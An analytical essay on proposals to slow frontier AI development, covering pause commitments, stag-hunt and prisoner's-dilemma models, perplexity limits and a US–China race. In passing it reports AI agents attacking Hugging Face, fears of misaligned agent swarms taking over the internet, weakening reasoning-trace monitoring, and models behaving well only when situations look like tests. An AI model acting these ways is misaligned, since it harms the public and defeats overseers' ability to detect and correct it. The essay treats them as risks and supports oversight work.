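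Moving staff may matter more than the six weeks. Amodei said that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to work indefinitely on alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. If 100 people do this work for a year, they will add 100 person-years to safety work and take the same amount from work on making models more capable. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

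In the same essay, Amodei called for slowing AI by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023, except that it would apply to all developers. As Johnson describes the proposal, new legislation could let a federal centre decide when a pause is needed. Amodei's position is consistent, because a rule that binds every developer solves the collective action problem. It also suggests that he continued to believe in the rule but no longer believed that one company should follow it alone.

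### How reliable a promise would have to be

The British limits discussed earlier give a rough idea of how much a promise to pause must reduce risk. If a company's work carries a 10% chance of killing everyone over ten years, the promise has to cut that chance by 99%, to 0.1%, to come within the upper limit.

For that to happen, the company must notice the danger in time, judge its safeguards honestly and keep the rule unchanged even when following it hurts its business. If each of these has a 90% chance, which is generous, and a pause removes all the danger when all three hold, the promise works 73% of the time. The risk then falls from 10% to 2.7%, which is a large improvement but still 27 times the limit. For the promise to work 99% of the time, each of the three would need a chance of about 99.7%, but Anthropic's promise lasted less than two and a half years.

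Even a perfect promise to pause covers only the company that makes it. If five developers contribute equally to a 10% risk and one stops, about 8% remains. By pausing, a company can bring its own conduct up to an absolute standard, which is most of what matters to someone like Pace, who thinks no company may take such a risk with other people's lives. But one company's pause cannot make the public safe. Anthropic was right about this in February, although it is a poor excuse for the company's own share of the risk.

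A promise can still be useful without reaching 99%. It makes a company build safeguards before it needs them, as ASL-3 did, and gives employees a specific commitment to cite when a manager wants to hurry. A written promise also lets outsiders see what a company gives up when it retreats, as Anthropic did in February.

A company could also make its promise harder to take back without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it can weaken a commitment without notice. It could instead require a year's notice or the consent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It could also give an outside reviewer the power to delay a training run, which METR lacks, though METR can publish its disagreement with a Risk Report. Each of these measures would reduce Anthropic's freedom to keep up with OpenAI, which is presumably why it has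 adopted none of them.

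## Agreements among companies to slow down together

A company that would lose too much by pausing alone might still pause alongside its rivals. The simplest offer it can make is "we will stop if you stop". Whether the companies can keep such a bargain depends on how much they trust each other and how much any of them could gain by cheating.

### The pause game

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The table shows invented payoffs, with A's first in each cell. Each payoff represents everything the company cares about, including its profits and its staff's survival.

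| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 for pausing and 2 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for pausing and 1 for racing. So A does best by doing whatever B does. Let *p* be the chance that B pauses. Pausing is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. Pausing is therefore at least as good as racing if *p* is at least 50%. This is Carlsmith's stag hunt again, with payoffs in place of risks. Two companies that both prefer a joint pause will race if each thinks the other is only 40% likely to pause.

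Now suppose that racing against a company that has paused is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the winner would dominate the whole market. Racing is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always one point more than pausing. Even a company that is certain its rival will pause does better by racing, so the game is now a prisoner's dilemma and only enforcement helps. A 2-point fine for racing would cut its payoff to 2 against a company that pauses and −1 against one that races, making pausing better in both cases.

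The stag hunt also gets harder with more companies. If five developers are involved and the pause is worthless unless all of them join, each will pause only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other four all will. If the four decide independently, each has to be about 84% likely to pause. Karnofsky also doubts that all the players want a joint pause. A developer that would rather race than see everyone stop won't join a voluntary agreement on any terms, so a government would have to compel it.

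### What verification adds

Verification means checking that the others have paused. In the stag hunt, it makes a company more confident that its rival is pausing and also limits its losses if the rival cheats. Suppose A would discover B's cheating early and start racing again, so that pausing while B races gives A a payoff of 0.8 instead of 0. Pausing is the better choice for A if B is more than about 17% likely to pause, so the companies need much less trust to begin with.

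In the prisoner's dilemma, information alone doesn't prevent racing, because A would race even if it could see that B had paused. But if the pause is meant to last, B can enforce it by threatening to start again as soon as it catches A racing. If A gets 4 for the first tenth of the period, before B catches it, and 1 for the rest, it averages 1.3 by cheating, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. The threat fails if a short head start is enough to win outright, which could happen with recursive self-improvement. Inspectors might then have only days to notice the cheating.

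### July to September 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees signed in July, describes something close to the stag hunt, with every company and country under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

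John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. This is a good reason, because in a stag hunt each company has to know that the others want a pause, as well as wanting one itself. Schulman hoped that developers would begin designing mechanisms for coordination without waiting for the government. The letter did not commit anyone to slow down.

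On 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist called for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development" in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He was particularly worried about monitoring, because OpenAI watches for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning its models write before they answer, and its tests indicated that this was becoming less reliable. He thought no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hoped for voluntary slowdowns until shared bars existed.

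Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. This is how a company in a stag hunt behaves when it wants a joint pause but doesn't expect one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described an existential debate inside OpenAI about how far and how fast the race could safely go.

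Amodei's first essay on pacing followed on 12 September. Two things had changed his mind: AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
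- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with them. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would make it easier for companies to trust a joint pause, but they can't force any company to join one. He also warned that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, with no obvious exception for products that might cause human extinction.

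Altman and Musk both said within days that AI development needed to slow down. In the game's terms, their statements should have raised each company's estimate of *p*, but probably not by much, because a company that intended to race would also have good reason to say so. OpenAI went slightly further in a policy statement that month, writing that the industry needs shared standards, including on when development should "slow or stop".

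On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms that it is voluntary. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

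The accord has some value because it includes both Musk's company and its main American rivals, but it is about auditing rather than slowing down. In Basu's summary, the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more independent, and Altman said it would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

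### The essays of 30 November

Amodei and Altman published new proposals on the same day in November. Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a more general power to control the pace of frontier AI development. He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model from November to at least January.

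The speed limit is the most original part. Amodei points out that AI companies have used AI to improve AI for years, for instance by having models write code that filters training data. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor with no human understanding or involvement. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a significantly better model, during which the developer could not use that model to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

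The wait would give people a chance to catch the failure Marks described, in which a subtly misaligned model helps build the next one. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait on its own. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on improving capabilities, though it may use it for safety research. Two weeks might be long enough to discover flagrant cheating, but it is probably too short to discover that a model behaves well only when its situation looks like a test.

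Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a different kind of proposal a few hours after Amodei. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as human abilities grow and as people become more confident in the safety measures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that developers would need safeguards before each increase. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for expressing concern as if he could do nothing about it. The criticism is partly fair, but OpenAI can control only its own pace, and Altman was asking for a rule that covers everyone.

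He and Brockman also wrote that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. A limit that rises over time is compatible with that, and it could slow development a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where it starts and who decides when to raise it.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Companies that agree to a shared limit need a common way to measure it. On 22 November Pachocki proposed using perplexity. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in text it did not see in training.

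The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both are better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing at random among four equally likely options. OpenAI measures the loss on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99.

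Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". He also published OpenAI's results for its models since GPT-3.5, although this would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. A METR staff member, speaking personally, thought such limits would be much better than limits on computing power, because much recent progress comes from using the same computing power more efficiently.

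The biggest weakness of a limit on perplexity is that it would cover only pretraining, and not the gains developers then make through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), noticed that OpenAI's perplexity figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models came out almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could have made most of its progress up to late 2025 without breaking the agreement. A limit would restrict developers more now, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

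On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and explained why he would not rely on loss alone. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), he compared two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it was the weaker model, scoring 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability compared with 149 for o3.

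Kaplan also thinks developers could very easily evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. The shift towards reinforcement learning is his most serious objection, because it means a limit on perplexity could make each new model more dangerous for its level of ability.

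The AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) is more favorable, concluding that the limit would be worth having but weaker than other plans. It illustrates the cheating problem with a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model might be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives the correct token a probability of zero. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a new training method was a legitimate improvement or a way around the rule, and Pachocki did not say who would decide.

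Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pretraining methods. They worry that researchers would otherwise keep inventing better training methods during the slowdown, and that developers could use them all at once when the limit rose or someone broke it. Thieves could also steal the methods in the meantime.

It is hard to say how much a limit would delay progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared models that anyone can download and that had equal perplexity. Their scores on a general index of ability rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a fixed limit, a delay of 11 months, with a range of 4 to 22. Ivanov doubts that the result applies to the leading companies, which would presumably move staff from pretraining to whatever the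 rule still allowed.

Kaplan wants to track three other things alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure. Even researchers with access to Anthropic's private data disagreed about whether the company had crossed its own threshold for that speed-up, and a treaty that depended on such a judgment would break down because its parties would disagree too. Perplexity may be a better basis for at least the first agreement, even if it is a worse measure of danger.

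### What the companies have bound themselves to do

None of these texts is legally binding. The table separates what the writers or signers promised from what they only proposed.

| Text | Promised | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing | Government support for tools to slow development |
| Pachocki, September | OpenAI will hold back further scaling "as needed" | Mandatory safety bars and international coordination |
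| Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Limits on pace, first among democracies and then worldwide |
| White House Accord, September | Internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight | Possible future laws |
| Pachocki on perplexity, November | No limit, but he published OpenAI's figures | Common limits for all developers |
| Amodei, November | A training delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day wait, as an experiment | A law with five elements, including a 60- to 90-day wait |
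| OpenAI, November | No specific limit | A rising ceiling on AI's abilities relative to people's |
| Kaplan, December | No limit, but he published Anthropic's figures | Several measurements in place of one |

Anthropic has promised the most, but its promises all require it to give up fairly little. It could make them firmer without Congress. California can fine developers that break their own safety frameworks, so Anthropic could make the 14-day wait enforceable by writing it into its policy. It could also remove the wait later, as it did with its commitment to pause.

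An absolute standard would need an acceptable level of risk, and neither the July letter nor Pachocki's September essay gives one. Critics who went through the later proposals in detail don't mention one either, though they would have had good reason to if the proposals had included it. Pachocki's milestone is still unspecified. Altman's ceiling rises with "confidence in safety measures", but even a reckless developer can be very confident in its safety measures.

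In Koessler and colleagues' terms, a perplexity limit would be a capability threshold without a risk threshold behind it. Developers could all obey the limit without anyone knowing whether it was safe. Suppose that slowing down halved Hubinger's 10% risk of extinction over ten years. This would be an enormous achievement, saving an expected 400 million lives, but the remaining risk would be about 0.5% a year, or 51 times the upper British limit. An agreement to slow down can easily be a large relative improvement and still fall short of an absolute standard. The Statement on Superintelligence gives no number either, but it does at least set conditions for going ahead.

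### Slowing down near a cliff

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the idea of pacing is a mistake. He compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where he thinks the only sensible thing is to stop the car. When Amodei proposed slowing down in September, Häggström likened it to dropping to 50 km/h. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that this had been too generous and he should have said 85 km/h.

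Häggström supports this with arithmetic. He assumes that once AI begins to improve itself in earnest, Anthropic will lose control after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, so Anthropic's plan gives humanity less than three extra months. He also assumes, in Amodei's favour, that no progress happens during each wait. But Anthropic can keep using the previous model. If that model does the research four fifths as fast as the new one would, each wait delays Anthropic by less than three days, and the total delay is about 17 days.

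The law that Amodei wants does much better by the same arithmetic. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is within the extra "year or two" that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström knows about the longer waits and objects that Amodei won't adopt them without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. In Häggström's view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. In the pause game, this amounts to saying that pausing alone is worth something, because a company that might kill everyone should count it as a gain when it stops taking part, whatever its rivals do.

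He takes a side in a wider argument about whether developers should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", or SURA. The writer Scott Alexander argued against SURA in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised his case.

The car comparison depends on how thick the fog is. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so at 50 km/h it needs less than a third of the distance it needs at 90. Slowing down may well save the car if the driver can see a little way ahead, but if the driver can see nothing, only stopping will. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether tests and evaluators would reveal the danger in time. Pachocki's admission that monitoring is getting less reliable supports Häggström. Slowing from 90 to 85 km/h shortens the braking distance by only about a tenth, so Häggström is right that the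 14-day wait changes very little by itself.

Anthropic could answer part of his complaint without any new law by announcing that it will wait 60 days as soon as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI agree to do the same. If they refused, Anthropic would have lost nothing, and everyone would know who had refused. Lawyers might worry about competition law, which may be one reason each company adopts the limits individually in Kaplan's description of Pachocki's plan.

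Mowshowitz is less hostile than Häggström to the details of Amodei's essay. He strongly agrees that a federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a developer from being sued for harm it causes. But he objects to the strategy as a whole. Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to improve the industry's safety practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices. He considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the improvement does not justify the faster race to superintelligence. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts this but thinks the effect would be weaker.

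### Whether slowing down suits the leaders

When the companies leading a race suggest that everyone slow down, people naturally suspect them of trying to protect their lead. Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has led critics to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. Those critics could also quote his claim that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

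Whether the suspicion is justified depends on the kind of rule. Suppose that the leader's best model scores 100 on an ability test and a rival's scores 80. If the rule lets each improve by 10 points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead while the rule lasts, which is roughly what a cartel would want. If the rule instead forbids anyone to go above 105, the leader soon has to stop and the rival catches up. The limits on perplexity are ceilings of this kind, so they would constrain the leader most. Amodei's waiting period also mainly constrains whoever has the best model. Audits and embedded evaluators, however, are harder on small companies, because large ones can afford them much more easily.

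So the proposals do not look much like an attempt to freeze the companies' ranking, although a ceiling could still help the leaders by saving them the cost of the next, more expensive model. The leaders' motives matter less than the text of the rule. A limit that protects the public still does so if it also pleases investors, but legislators should be wary of a draft that leaves every company's position unchanged and costs only newcomers money.

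### What extra time is worth, and China

Even a short delay has some value. Carlsmith's threshold for humanity as a whole is 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, so by that standard Häggström's 84 days would be worth having if they lowered the risk by more than about 0.02 points. This is a reason to accept the delay, but not to be satisfied with it. Larsen and colleagues similarly argue that stored-up progress cancels the benefit of a delay only if the later surge does more harm than the extra time did good, and that there may be no surge if governments raise the limits gradually or keep them. They also think the benefit of having a real standard, which people could then improve, probably outweighs the danger that a weak one would crowd out something better.

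Amodei thinks people can use the time gained by slowing down much better now than in 2023, when campaigners first proposed a pause. Models then could barely act on their own, and he compares studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

He still calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that pacing works only if countries do it together. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the pause might last only until the Chinese companies caught up or the US government feared they would.

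This is a real difficulty, but it applies to slowing down as well as to stopping. Suppose that American developers are 12 months ahead and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If the Americans stop completely, they lose their lead after 12 months. If they slow to half speed, they lose it after 24 months, in which they make 12 months' worth of progress. Either way, they have delayed their own work by 12 months, the length of their lead. Fear of China is therefore a reason to limit the total delay, but not a reason to prefer slowing to stopping.

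It matters when the leading companies use their lead. If the danger rises as steeply near the end as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes, a full stop at that point would help more than a mild slowdown now. But the companies would have to recognise that point and agree that it had come, which would be easier with an agreement already in place. A complete stop could also last 15 months instead of 12 if restrictions on chip exports held Chinese developers to 80% of their present speed. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

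Only an agreement that includes China would remove the time limit altogether. Pachocki wants governments to make international coordination a top priority, while Amodei puts it last among his three steps, though he says they need not come strictly in order. So far the United States and China have a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help each side learn about an accident but would not let either check whether the other had stopped training.
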